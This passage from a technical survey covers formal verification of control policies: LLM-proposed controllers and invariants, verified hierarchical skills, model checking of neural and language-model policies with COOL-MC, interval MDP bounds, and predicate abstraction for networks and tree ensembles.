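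The best program also failed to finish 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, the target thickness was 2 mm and the slab had reached 5.400015 mm. The mill allowed a reduction of 3.4 mm, which was 0.000015 mm too little to finish in one pass, so the program skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm instead. The simulator ignores requests below 1 mm, so the thickness didn't change, and the program repeated the request until time ran out. The program had broken no safety rule, and no specification required it to make progress. An early version of the checking tool also gave invalid proofs of a fourth rule for 63 programs because it treated the reduction as a constant.

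Other researchers ask the language model for a controller and an invariant together, which can give a proof that holds for unlimited time. *BarrierBench* (2025), by Taheri, Taban and colleagues, collects 100 systems, 68 of which need a controller. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 from a single prompt, and 90 when it was given similar solved problems and feedback from a solver. It therefore solved at least 58 of the 68 that need a controller. Some of the systems are easier than they look. For example, one has four variables, but each has its own control input of unlimited strength, so the controller can push each variable back towards zero.

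Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, give an example with limited controls:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 + u_0, \qquad \dot x_2 = -0.3x_1 - 0.2(1+\cos x_1)x_2 - 0.1x_1^3 + u_1,$$

where the dots denote rates of change and both controls must stay between −1 and 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter the disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed $u_0 = -x_1/(1+x_1^2)$ and $u_1 = -x_2/(1+x_2^2)$, with the disc of radius 1 around the origin as the invariant. The two discs don't touch, so it is enough to show that the state always moves inwards at the edge of the invariant. There, the squared distance from the origin shrinks at the rate

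$$2\left(\frac{x_1^2}{1+x_1^2} + \frac{x_2^2}{1+x_2^2}\right) - \frac{7-x_1^2}{5}\,x_1x_2 + 0.4\,(1+\cos x_1)\,x_2^2.$$

On the edge, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. The first term is then at least 1, the second is at least −0.7 and the last is never negative, so the rate is at least 0.3.

The solver could not settle this last inequality within its 30-second limit because of the cosine. The language model instead proved it in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs exactly, on the third attempt. Exact checking also avoids the rounding errors that can affect numerical searches for invariants. Across 105 problems, some without a controller, the method verified 81 (77%), compared with 60% for a single attempt without feedback.

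A proof also depends on who writes the specification. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025) uses a solver to check robot code against a task specification, but a language model writes the specification as well as the code. If the model misunderstands the instruction, the code can pass the check and still do the wrong thing.

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) has language models write the weights of small neural networks instead of code. Storm then checks each network in a finite MDP. In one task, a taxi must complete two jobs and, until then, must never carry a passenger while it has less than 4 units of fuel. All six attempts ended with a network that satisfies this property with probability 1.

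In one of those attempts, the language model edited a network that already satisfied the property to make it agree more often with a table of optimal actions. The share of states where the network chose an optimal action rose from 38% to 98.4%, but the probability of satisfying the property fell from 1 to 0. The language model repaired the network after one round of feedback from the model checker. The largest of these models had 16,496 states.

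## Checking a high-level plan over learned navigation skills

Many long tasks divide into parts that a robot can learn separately. A delivery robot, for example, can learn to cross each room of a warehouse before anyone chooses its route. The policy for one part is called a skill, and it may be a neural network that is hard to check over many steps. A model checker instead examines a small high-level model that treats each skill as a single action. The iCub researchers divided the work in a similar way, but they wrote the arm's low-level motions by hand and took their behaviour for granted. If the robot learns its skills, someone also has to establish what each one does.

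### One action for each skill

Suppose a robot has to get from a hall, through a storeroom, to a loading bay. The storeroom has a west door and an east door, and forklifts drive past the east one. The high-level model needs four numbers:

| Situation | Skill | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| In the hall | Go to the west door | 0.95 |
| In the hall | Go to the east door | 0.99 |
| In the storeroom, entered from the west | Cross to the loading bay | 0.98 |
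| In the storeroom, entered from the east | Cross to the loading bay | 0.80 |

If every failure is a collision, the western route succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 and the eastern route with 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. Only the western route satisfies P≥0.9 [¬collision U goal]. The model has five states: the hall, the loading bay, failure, and two for the storeroom, one for each side from which the robot can enter. The number of states doesn't depend on how many positions the robot and the forklifts can occupy.

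The storeroom needs two states because the crossing skill's success rate depends on where it starts. If the model merged them and used the average success rate of 89%, the plan would take the eastern route with a predicted success rate of 88%, when the true rate is 79%.

### A finite model of each room

In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2025), Delgrange, Avni and colleagues apply this design to an agent that crosses several rooms while avoiding moving obstacles. The engineer supplies a map of which rooms connect, but no equations for what happens inside them. The agent practises in a simulator and learns one policy for each exit from a room. Each policy has a reach-avoid objective, to leave by that exit without hitting anything.

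To calculate how often a policy succeeds, the method learns a finite MDP of the room, called a latent model. A neural network $\phi$, the encoder, assigns each situation in the room one of finitely many codes. The policy chooses its action from the code alone, so the same policy can run in the real room and in the latent model. A model checker can then compute the policy's value in the latent model.

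The codes merge different situations, as the leaves of a U-tree do, so the latent model is only approximate. Its error is the transition loss

$$L_P = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\; D\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\; \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big).$$

Here $\phi P$ gives the true probabilities of the next code, $\bar P$ gives the latent model's probabilities, and $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For example, if the true probabilities of codes A and B are 0.7 and 0.3, and the latent model's are 0.6 and 0.4, then $D$ is 0.1. The average covers the states and actions that occur when the policy runs for a long time.

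The loss limits how wrong the model checker's answer can be. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's value in the real room and $\bar V(\phi(s))$ its value in the latent model. Both are discounted, so a success after $j$ steps counts as $\gamma^j$ instead of 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\,\big|V(s) - \bar V(\phi(s))\big| \le \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a small error at every step adds up over the run. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 100.

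This inequality bounds an average over all the states the policy visits, but the engineer usually cares about the states where the task starts. The corresponding bound for those states is $L_P / (\xi_{\text{reset}}(1-\gamma))$, where $\xi_{\text{reset}}$ is the fraction of steps on which a new episode begins. Since $1/\xi_{\text{reset}}$ is the average length of an episode, this bound is much looser when episodes are long.

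Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the researchers estimate the loss from simulation. After each step, they look up the probability that the latent model gave to the code that came next. The estimate is one minus the average of these probabilities. If they sample enough transitions, the true loss is less than the estimate plus $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number needed follows the same formula as for RNN-ProVe, with $\ln(1/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(2/\delta)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 15,000 transitions. Results of this form are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

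### From copying a policy to training it on the codes

The latent model and its bound come from earlier work by Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*. They recorded a trained network's behaviour, then trained an autoencoder, which compresses its input like the bottlenecks used on recurrent networks, together with a new policy that imitates the original using only the compressed codes. Some bits of each code record facts such as "collision", so compression cannot lose them.

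Their codes had 9 to 16 bits, which allows 512 to 65,536 latent states, few enough for a model checker to handle. On five standard control tasks, including cart-pole and mountain car, the copied policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals. The estimated transition loss mostly ended between 0.2 and 0.6.

During training, the encoder could collapse and give nearly every situation the same code. On cart-pole it ended up with two codes unless the training repeated situations with rare codes more often. The method also minimised a different measure of error as a stand-in for the loss in the bound. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), by the same three researchers, addressed these problems with a new training objective, which made distillation up to ten times faster and generally gave more accurate latent models.

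Both methods still train a network and then copy it. The guarantee applies only to the copy, and a task with many skills needs many copies. The 2025 method, WAE-DQN, avoids this by training the policy on the codes from the start. It repeats three steps:

1. The agent encodes its situation, acts on the code, and stores what happened.
2. The encoder and the latent model are adjusted to reduce the transition loss.
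3. DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action, updates the policy with the codes as its input.

The policy therefore needs no separate copying phase. The codes also tend to group situations of similar value, which helps the policy learn. But the meaning of the codes changes while the policy is learning from them. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, an earlier version of the work, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) stabilise training by also keeping a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly.

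Similar rooms can share the same codes and policies. The researchers therefore trained four policies, one for each direction, instead of the 36 that nine rooms with four exits each would need if they shared none.

### Lifting the bound to the whole route

Once the skills are fixed, the planner works in an MDP with one state for each way of entering a room and one for failure. A square of nine rooms has 24 such entries, so the high-level model has 25 states. By comparison, one room of 20 × 20 cells allows up to 160,000 arrangements of the agent and a single obstacle.

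The probability of moving on to the next room is the skill's discounted value, and the remaining probability leads to failure. These values multiply across rooms to give the discount for the whole run. If the agent spends three steps in one room and three in the next, the product is $\gamma^3 \cdot \gamma^3 = \gamma^6$. Delgrange and colleagues prove that this small model gives the same value as the full model for a given set of skills. They also prove that an optimal planner needs to remember only which room the agent came from.

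The proof uses the true values of the skills, but the planner has only the latent ones. A further theorem bounds the resulting error for the whole route:

$$|V - \bar V| \le \frac{L_I + K\,\mathbb{E}_{R,d}\big[L_P^{R,d}\big]}{\xi_{\text{reset}}\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

$L_P^{R,d}$ is the transition loss in room $R$ for the policy that leaves in direction $d$, averaged over the rooms and directions the plan uses. $L_I$ is the latent model's error in representing how the agent enters each room. The constant $K$ accounts for the difference between the states the agent visits in training and those it visits when following the plan.

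For example, suppose a latent model is accurate everywhere except in one corner, where its loss is 0.2. In training, the agent starts at random places and spends 5% of its time in that corner, so the average loss is 0.01. If the plan always brings the agent in through a door in the corner, it might spend half its time there, and the average loss would be 0.1, so $K$ must be at least 10.

The theorem requires training to cover every state that the skill can encounter under the plan. Without such conditions, the losses in the separate rooms may be unrelated to the loss over the whole route, according to the 2024 version. That version also gives a formula for part of $K$ when training and the plan use the same entry states with different probabilities. The formula raises the largest ratio between those probabilities to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of only 1.1 and 100 states,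 the result is nearly 14,000.

### Results in a grid and in Doom

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in two environments. In the grid, obstacles patrol the rooms, move at random or chase the agent, and can follow it from room to room. The other is an eight-room map in the video game Doom, where enemies pursue and attack the agent and new ones appear about every 60 steps. The agent receives a single frame of the game along with its own speed, direction and health.

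Ordinary DQN struggled to reach the goal in the nine-room grid, even with extra rewards for getting closer, three lives, and a time limit five times that of the agents training in single rooms. The two-level controller did much better. In the table, the success rate is the share of simulated runs that reached the goal, and the last two columns give discounted values with $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Environment | Rooms | Initial obstacles | Lives | Success rate | Predicted value | Measured value |
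|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 | 11 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid | 9 | 11 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid | 25 | 23 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 25 | 23 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 49 | 47 | 7 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | 8 | – | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | 14 | – | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | 20 | – | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

With the same skills and latent models throughout, the Doom predictions are within 4% of the measured values for 8 and 14 enemies, but about 26% too high for 20 enemies. The skills were also reusable in grids of up to 25 rooms, but the controller almost always failed with 49 rooms.

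The grid predictions are much worse. With three lives and nine rooms, the prediction is 43 times the measured value. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid predictions consistent with the observations because they lie between the measured value and the success rate. This test is weak because almost any prediction would fall between 0.010 and 0.70.

The formal bounds do not help here because they are too loose at these losses. The estimated losses range from 0.32, for leaving a Doom room to the right, to 0.78, for leaving a grid room to the left. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 0.32 gives an average error of at most 32, but the values lie between 0 and 1, so any bound above 1 is uninformative. Even an estimated loss of zero would give a bound of 0.99, because of the 0.01 margin on the estimate.

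To guarantee an average error of at most 0.05, the loss would have to be about 0.0005. Confirming a loss that small, with a margin of half its size, would take about 24 million transitions. The bound for the whole route is looser still, and the published results don't include values for $K$ or the entrance loss. The evidence for the Doom controller is therefore the close match between prediction and simulation.

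Part of the problem is how the loss is estimated. Suppose an obstacle moves left or right with equal probability, and the latent model predicts exactly these probabilities. The true loss is zero, but the estimate is 0.5 because the model gave a probability of 0.5 to whichever move occurred. Delgrange and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that randomness in the latent model inflates the estimate. In rooms full of unpredictable obstacles, the estimate may never come close to zero, however good the model is. A tighter estimator might make the theorem useful without any change to the skills.

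Discounting also makes the values hard to use for checking safety. A success after 130 steps counts as only 0.27, so a value of 0.24 could mean that the agent usually succeeds slowly or that it rarely succeeds. The value is never higher than the probability of success, so it could serve as a lower bound, but a weak one for long routes.

### Skills that can follow one another for ever

Some tasks, such as patrolling a building or carrying parts between two machines, have no end. Skills that usually succeed are not enough for these tasks, because small risks add up. If each skill succeeds with probability 0.99 regardless of earlier outcomes, the probability of never failing is zero.

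In *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, Wang and Zhu require every skill to succeed from every allowed starting state. Their tool, VEL-∞, takes a specification built from a few commands: achieve a goal, ensure a safety condition throughout, do one thing after another, choose between alternatives, and repeat. In one example, a robot must reach a first room and then circle through four others forever without touching a wall. The tool turns the specification into a graph whose nodes are regions of the state space and whose edges are skills that lead from one region to the next.

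The proof requires each skill to end where the next one is known to work. Suppose a robot shuttles between stations A and B. The outward skill works from anywhere within 10 cm of A and ends within 5 cm of B. The return skill works from anywhere within 5 cm of B and ends within 12 cm of A. Both skills work on the first lap, but the second lap may start 12 cm from A, where nobody has shown that the outward skill works. If the return skill instead ends within 8 cm of A, each lap starts where the outward skill works, and the robot can keep going forever.

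In general, let $\text{Start}_i$ be the set of states from which skill $i$ provably works and $\text{End}_i$ a set that contains every state in which it can finish. A loop of $n$ skills can repeat without limit if

$$\text{End}_1 \subseteq \text{Start}_2,\quad \dots,\quad \text{End}_{n-1} \subseteq \text{Start}_n,\quad \text{End}_n \subseteq \text{Start}_1.$$

This is the invariant argument used for single programs, except that the robot only has to return to the set once per lap instead of staying in it at every step. It may go far outside the set in between, as long as the skills keep it safe.

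VEL-∞ constructs each skill in three stages. It first trains a neural network by reinforcement learning and estimates how many steps the skill needs. It then distils the network into a separate linear law for each step,

$$u_t = W_t s_t + b_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the action, and the numbers in $W_t$ and $b_t$ depend on how long the skill has been running. The tool keeps these laws as close to the network as it can while satisfying the proof. Finally, it uses over-approximated reachable sets to prove that the skill stays safe and always ends in its goal region.

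The linear laws are compact, needing only six numbers per step for a robot with two position variables and two controls. Distillation can also correct the network's mistakes. In the circling task, the robot hit a wall on the way between two rooms when it followed the trained network, but not when it followed the verified laws.

After proving a skill, VEL-∞ shrinks the next skill's starting region to a box around the states where the proven skill can end. If the outward skill always ends within 3 cm of B, the return skill only has to work from within that distance. This makes the next proof easier, but the last skill in the loop has to return to a region that earlier steps may have shrunk. If several loops are possible, the tool prefers the one with the fewest steps.

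Wang and Zhu obtained verified controllers for all eight tasks they tried, including a shuttling mountain car and a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor that visits three positions in turn. None of the five learning methods they compared with VEL-∞ offers a guarantee. VEL-∞ needed the fewest practice steps on every task except one, where the agent only had to reach a region and stay there. The practice needed grew linearly as they extended the quadrotor's loop from three skills to six.

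These proofs need much more knowledge than the Doom experiment did. The equations of motion must be known, and random disturbances must stay within fixed limits. The largest system, the quadrotor, has six state variables, and the obstacles in the room tasks are fixed walls. Wang and Zhu acknowledge that computing reachable sets may not scale to complex dynamics. The specification language also covers only part of LTL.

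### Small plans and unusual entries

Both methods limit the size of the model as Pathak and colleagues hoped in 2013. The high-level model grows with the map or the specification, not with the number of states inside a room. Engineers can also reuse a skill in several places. The hope that this would make the whole agent verifiable is only partly fulfilled, because the high-level result is only as reliable as the facts about the skills. Wang and Zhu prove these facts for small systems with known equations, but in the Doom rooms the facts are still estimates. People also still supply much of the hierarchy, as either a map of the rooms or a list of goals and regions.

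The method is weakest when the agent switches from one skill to the next. The grid results may show an example. The agents learned the room skills with one life, but most later tests gave the agent three to seven. An agent that enters a room with three lives is in a state that training did not include, which would break the theorem's coverage condition. For nine rooms, the prediction was less than twice the measured value with one life, but 43 times too high with three. Delgrange and colleagues do not test this explanation.

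The high-level model also assumes that the situation when the agent enters a room depends only on the door it uses. An enemy that chases the agent through a door makes the next room harder than usual, but the model averages this case with easier entries. The researchers estimated the distribution of entries by choosing skills at random, so the final plan may produce a different mix of easy and hard entries.

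Rare situations are also where the latent model's guarantees are weakest. If two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same code, the 2024 version bounds the difference between their values by

$$|V(s_1)-V(s_2)| \le \frac{L_P}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\xi(s_1)} + \frac{1}{\xi(s_2)}\right),$$

where $\xi(s)$ is the fraction of time the agent spends in state $s$. For a state that occurs once in 10,000 steps, $1/\xi(s)$ is 10,000. The average loss can therefore be small even if the latent model is badly wrong about an unusual entry.

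An unusual entry is easier to detect in Wang and Zhu's method. Each verified skill has an explicit starting region, so the robot can check whether it is inside before it begins. If it is outside, the proof no longer applies, and the robot can stop or switch to a backup. A delay in the middle of a skill could be more dangerous, because the linear laws depend on the step count and the robot would apply them in the wrong place. The Doom agent has no comparable check before it starts a skill. Its encoder gives every image one of the usual codes, so an unfamiliar situation can get the same code as an ordinary one.

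## Checking a neural policy without making it smaller

Most of the methods so far replace the network, restrict it or guard it before the proof begins. There is a strong argument that these steps are unnecessary in a finite environment. A model checker such as Storm works on the induced Markov chain, and building that chain requires only the policy's action in each state. Running the network once per state gives those actions, however large the network is. A decision tree that chose the same actions would give the same chain and the same proof.

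### Building only the states the policy can reach

COOL-MC, a tool that Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez published in 2022, applies this idea to trained policies. It starts with a model of the environment as an MDP and builds the chain in four steps:

1. Begin with the initial state.
2. Run the network on that state and record its action.
3. Add the states to which this action can lead, with their probabilities from the MDP.
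4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state where the property is still undecided, then pass the finished chain to Storm.

In the corridor example, checking the policy takes two queries to the network, one at start and one near the obstacle. If the network picks the slow action near the obstacle, the collision probability is 3.2%, regardless of the network's size. Size affects only the time per query, and the number of reachable states limits the method. A recurrent network doesn't fit this scheme directly, because its hidden state would have to be part of every state in the chain.

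Gross (2026) applied COOL-MC to a policy that maintains three bridges for 20 years. Each bridge has a condition rating from 0 (failed) to 9. Every year the policy chooses no work, minor work, major work or replacement for each bridge, within a budget that renews every four years. The policy's network has four hidden layers of 512 units, far more than the ACAS Xu networks have.

| Event within 20 years | Probability | States in the chain | Total time |
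|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 27,856 | 51 s |
| A bridge becomes critical | 11.9% | 13,766 | 20 s |
| A bridge becomes poor | 36.2% | 5,174 | 6.5 s |
| The budget runs out | 0.0001% | 27,033 | 57 s |

The chain for "poor" is the smallest because COOL-MC stops following a run as soon as one bridge becomes poor. The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions, while the largest of these chains has 227,468 transitions. Most of the reduction in transitions comes from leaving out the 60 or so actions that the policy doesn't choose in a typical state.

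Gross describes the failure probability as slightly above the minimum of zero. For bridges, a failure in one network out of 28 is a poor result. But it is weak evidence about real bridges, because Gross made up most of the deterioration rates.

The same procedure can test whether a policy needs all its inputs. Gross replaced the exact rating of the first bridge with one of three coarse values and rebuilt the chain. The failure probability barely changed, so the policy could use a cruder inspection of that bridge without becoming less safe.

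### When the whole model is still small enough to solve

In a second 2026 paper with the same main title, *COOL-MC*, Gross checked a policy that orders blood platelets, which expire within about five days. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the policy reaches only 5,209 of them in the check for shortages. The probability that the stock runs out within 200 steps (100 days) is 2.9%.

Another query gives a 1.5% probability that the stock drops to zero directly from five or more units. About half of all shortages therefore come without a low-stock warning, which the average reward would not reveal.

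Storm could also solve the full platelet model, and the lowest achievable probability of a shortage is about 3 in 10 billion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network because it also had to limit waste, while a policy that only avoids shortages can order more than it needs. Even so, there is little reason to verify a learned policy when the model checker can compute a much safer one.

The case for COOL-MC is therefore strongest when an MDP is too large to build but the policy reaches only a manageable part of it. Gross expects such cases as models become more detailed. That is plausible, but Storm could solve the full model in both the bridge and the platelet study, so neither study is an example.

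### How random policies enlarge the chain

Many training algorithms produce a policy that chooses its actions at random. COOL-MC originally followed only the most probable action in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024) extended it in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* to follow every action that has a nonzero probability.

The table compares the two versions on three games. The player crosses a road in Freeway, climbs a wall while objects fall in Crazy Climber, and dodges two moving obstacles in Avoidance.

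| Game and event | Most probable action only | All possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 70%; 123 states, 2.5 s | 70%; 496 states, 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0%; 8,192 states, 146 s | 100%; 40,960 states, 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 84%; 625 states, 1.5 s | 84%; 15,625 states, 1,325 s |

In all three games, the random policy, like the iCub's, gives every action some probability, so the chain must include every action. The policy therefore reaches as many states as the full MDP contains, and the method loses its main advantage.

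In Crazy Climber, a policy that always takes the most probable action never causes a collision. The random policy occasionally picks a worse action, and over an unlimited number of steps a tiny risk per step makes a collision certain. Checking one version therefore does not verify the other. If engineers plan to run only the most probable action after training, they should verify that version, which also gives a smaller chain.

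Storm built and checked the full Crazy Climber model in 0.4 seconds without the network, so nearly all of the 1,313 seconds went into querying the network and building the chain from its outputs.

### Language models as policies

The same procedure works if a large language model chooses the actions. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, define such a policy as

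$$\pi(s) = O\big(f(I(s))\big),$$

where $I$ turns the state into a written prompt, $f$ is the language model and $O$ extracts an action from its answer. If the answer contains no valid action, $O$ can substitute a default. The proof applies to this whole combination, so a different prompt requires a new check.

The experiments covered five small open models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes. Under four of the models, the agent falls into a hole with a probability of 96% to 98%, compared with 18% under a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

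The fifth model, Mistral, never falls in, but it also never reaches the goal, because its chain has only four states and the goal is six moves from the start. The chain matches a policy that always chooses "up", with the agent sliding back and forth along the top row. A property that combined safety with reaching the goal would have exposed this failure.

In a taxi task, three of the five models are certain to run out of fuel, even though the prompt gives them the taxi's position and fuel level and the position of the fuel station. Gross and colleagues wanted to show that the check is feasible and did not try to find good prompts. The results are also a poor guide to current language models, which are far more capable.

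Time per query matters much more here than for an ordinary policy network. DeepSeek-R1, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, took over four hours to go through the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. A version of Gemma 3 took 3 seconds for all 17. DeepSeek-R1 is probably slow because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. On a stock-trading task, it did not finish within five hours, while Llama 3.2 went through 691 states in about 11 minutes.

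Language models normally choose their words at random, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. The proof does not cover a model that runs without fixed seeds. Checking such a model would require the probability of each action, which their software for running the models did not provide.

### Letting a language model write the network

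Weight-space programming avoids slow queries to a language model during checking. The language model writes the weights of a small network once, and the checker then queries only that network, which always returns the same output for the same state.

Writing useful weights by hand is possible because simple rules translate directly into network units. For a whole number $x$ and a threshold $c$,

$$\mathrm{relu}(x-c+1) - \mathrm{relu}(x-c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \ge c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

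where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Two units can therefore test whether a taxi has at least 4 units of fuel. A unit in the next layer can combine several such tests, and a large weight from there to an output selects the action. The result is close to a list of rules in the form of a network.

Gross tested this in November 2026 with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. All 18 networks for three tasks reached the best possible probability of success before the language models received any feedback. In one of the tasks, Frozen Lake, the best possible probability of reaching the goal is 82%.

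The share of good decisions a network makes is a poor substitute for checking whole runs. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their other choices did not affect the outcome. Conversely, one taxi network broke its fuel requirement when its choices improved.

Gross also checked the six networks written for two taxi jobs on a version with three. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The original check could not have found this failure, because it stopped exploring once the second job was done. A proof built from reachable states covers only those states, so the policy needs to be checked again whenever the task or the starting state changes.

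These networks have at most two hidden layers of 32 units. Even at that size, the weights had the wrong shape in 40 of 95 answers, nearly always because a matrix had one or two rows too many or too few. The checker could handle a much larger network, but the language model has to write out every number, so the method still produces compact policies.

### Probability bounds for continuous states

COOL-MC has to list the states one by one, which is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) group the states into regions instead. A probabilistic policy may choose an action with different probabilities in different parts of a region, so they record a range for each probability. The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition has a lowest and a highest probability.

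To find the ranges, a solver computes the highest and lowest score the network can give each action anywhere in the region. The highest score for one action, combined with the lowest scores for the others, gives an upper limit on that action's probability. The solver represents the on-or-off state of each hidden unit as an integer variable, so a larger network again makes the computation harder.

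The risk of failure within $k$ steps then has the upper bound

$$\hat p_k(\hat s) = \max_j \max_q \sum_{\hat s'} q(\hat s')\,\hat p_{k-1}(\hat s').$$

Here $j$ runs over the pieces into which the method divides region $\hat s$, and $q$ runs over all probabilities within the ranges for piece $j$. The bound is 1 for any region that contains a failure state, and when no steps remain it is 0 for all other regions. Bacci and Parker prove that the true risk from every state in the region is at most $\hat p_k(\hat s)$.

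Suppose a car accelerates with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and otherwise brakes. If the later risk is at most 0.20 after accelerating and at most 0.01 after braking, the overall risk is at most 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067. This bound may be too pessimistic, because the network might accelerate most often where there is plenty of room.

Splitting the region by distance to the car ahead can lower the bound. Suppose the highest probability of accelerating in the near half is 0.2 and the later risks are unchanged. The bound there is 0.048. In the far half, suppose the highest probability is still 0.3, but the later risk after accelerating is only 0.05. The bound there is 0.022. The bound for the whole region is the larger of the two, so it falls from 0.067 to 0.048. The method samples the network to decide where to split, and keeps splitting until the ranges are narrower than a limit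 set by the user.

Bacci and Parker tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. The table gives some of their results.

| Task | Steps | Regions | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, few starting states | 20 | Rectangles | 0 | 1 min |
| Keep a ball bouncing, many starting states | 20 | Rectangles | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Keep a ball bouncing, many starting states | 20 | Octagons | 0 | 33 min |
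| Follow a car without hitting it, coarse division | 7 | Rectangles | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Follow a car without hitting it, finer division | 7 | Octagons | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Balance a pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.057 | 69 min |

For the car, the bound fell from 62% to 3.1% although the task stayed the same. A high bound may therefore reflect the regions more than the risk. The numbers of steps are also small, typically the largest the method could check within three hours.

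Gross and Spieker note that Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker showed in 2021 how to prove safety over unlimited time for some deterministic neural policies.

### The same method for networks and trees

None of this shows whether a compact policy would have taken less computation to check, because the methods for networks and trees usually differ. Policy predicate abstraction allows a closer comparison. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced it for networks. The method describes each state by a few true-or-false statements, called predicates, and groups states for which the same predicates are true into one abstract state.

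An abstract state $\hat s$ has a transition to $\hat s'$ under action $a$ if a solver can find a state $s$ in $\hat s$ and a state $s'$ in $\hat s'$ such that

$$\pi(s) = a \quad\text{and}\quad a \text{ can lead from } s \text{ to } s'.$$

If no path of such transitions leads from the start to an unsafe state, the policy is safe for any number of steps.

Suppose a robot is a whole number of steps from a wall, drives forward if it is at least three steps away, and otherwise turns. The single predicate "the robot has hit the wall" is enough to prove the policy safe, because the robot can hit the wall only by driving forward from one step away, and the policy turns at that distance.

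Suppose the robot would drive into the wall if it were moving fast, but it always slows down in time. The abstraction then contains a path to a collision that no real run follows. Unlike Trainify, the method tests whether the path is real. It finds that the path is a false alarm and adds a predicate such as "the robot is moving fast".

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, applied the same method to tree ensembles. A tree ensemble adds up the scores that many decision trees give each action and picks the action with the highest total. They trained the ensembles to imitate neural policies and checked both, changing only the solver that decides whether a transition exists. They used Marabou for the networks and Veritas for the ensembles, each designed for that kind of policy.

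Veritas accepts only limits on single variables, whereas many transitions depend on conditions such as $y - x = 3$. Jain and colleagues turn each condition into extra trees. In any state that violates the condition, these trees subtract so much from the action's score that it cannot be the highest. The encoding grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, so it is practical only when that number is small.

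The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages and storing aircraft parts for Airbus. Each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. With one exception, the ensembles were faster to check than the networks, often by orders of magnitude. For several pairs, the check proved the ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, but ran out of time on the network. The ensembles performed about as well as the networks on most tasks, though the aircraft-parts task was sometimes hard to learn.

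This is good evidence that the form of a policy affects how hard it is to check. The ensembles' advantage need not come from a shorter description, since the largest ones Jain and colleagues tried, with 30 trees of depth 15, could have nearly a million leaves. But the advantage does depend on the solver. Checking the ensembles with the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi took at least ten times as long on all but the smallest problems. A faster solver for networks could therefore narrow the gap, and tools that verify a network's individual decisions have improved greatly.

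Trees also made other tools usable. The model checker nuXmv, which has no special support for learned policies, matched or beat predicate abstraction on some of the ensembles. With the networks, its only success was finding unsafe runs in the delivery task.

The way Jain and colleagues selected policies somewhat favours the trees. They trained tree ensembles with many different settings, discarded any that failed in simulation, and chose those with the highest reward, preferring smaller ones in a tie. They filtered the networks for reward and safety in a similar way, but did not select for small size.

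A final task used TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with distance sensors. The property to check was that the robot never drives into an obstacle that starts $K$ steps ahead. For a safe network, checking time stayed constant as $K$ grew, because the proof depends only on what happens right in front of the obstacle, as in the wall example.

A second network was unsafe, but the ensembles that imitated it were safe because they turned at the last step, where the network drove on. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence. In the Pong case, copying had the opposite effect and introduced a flaw.

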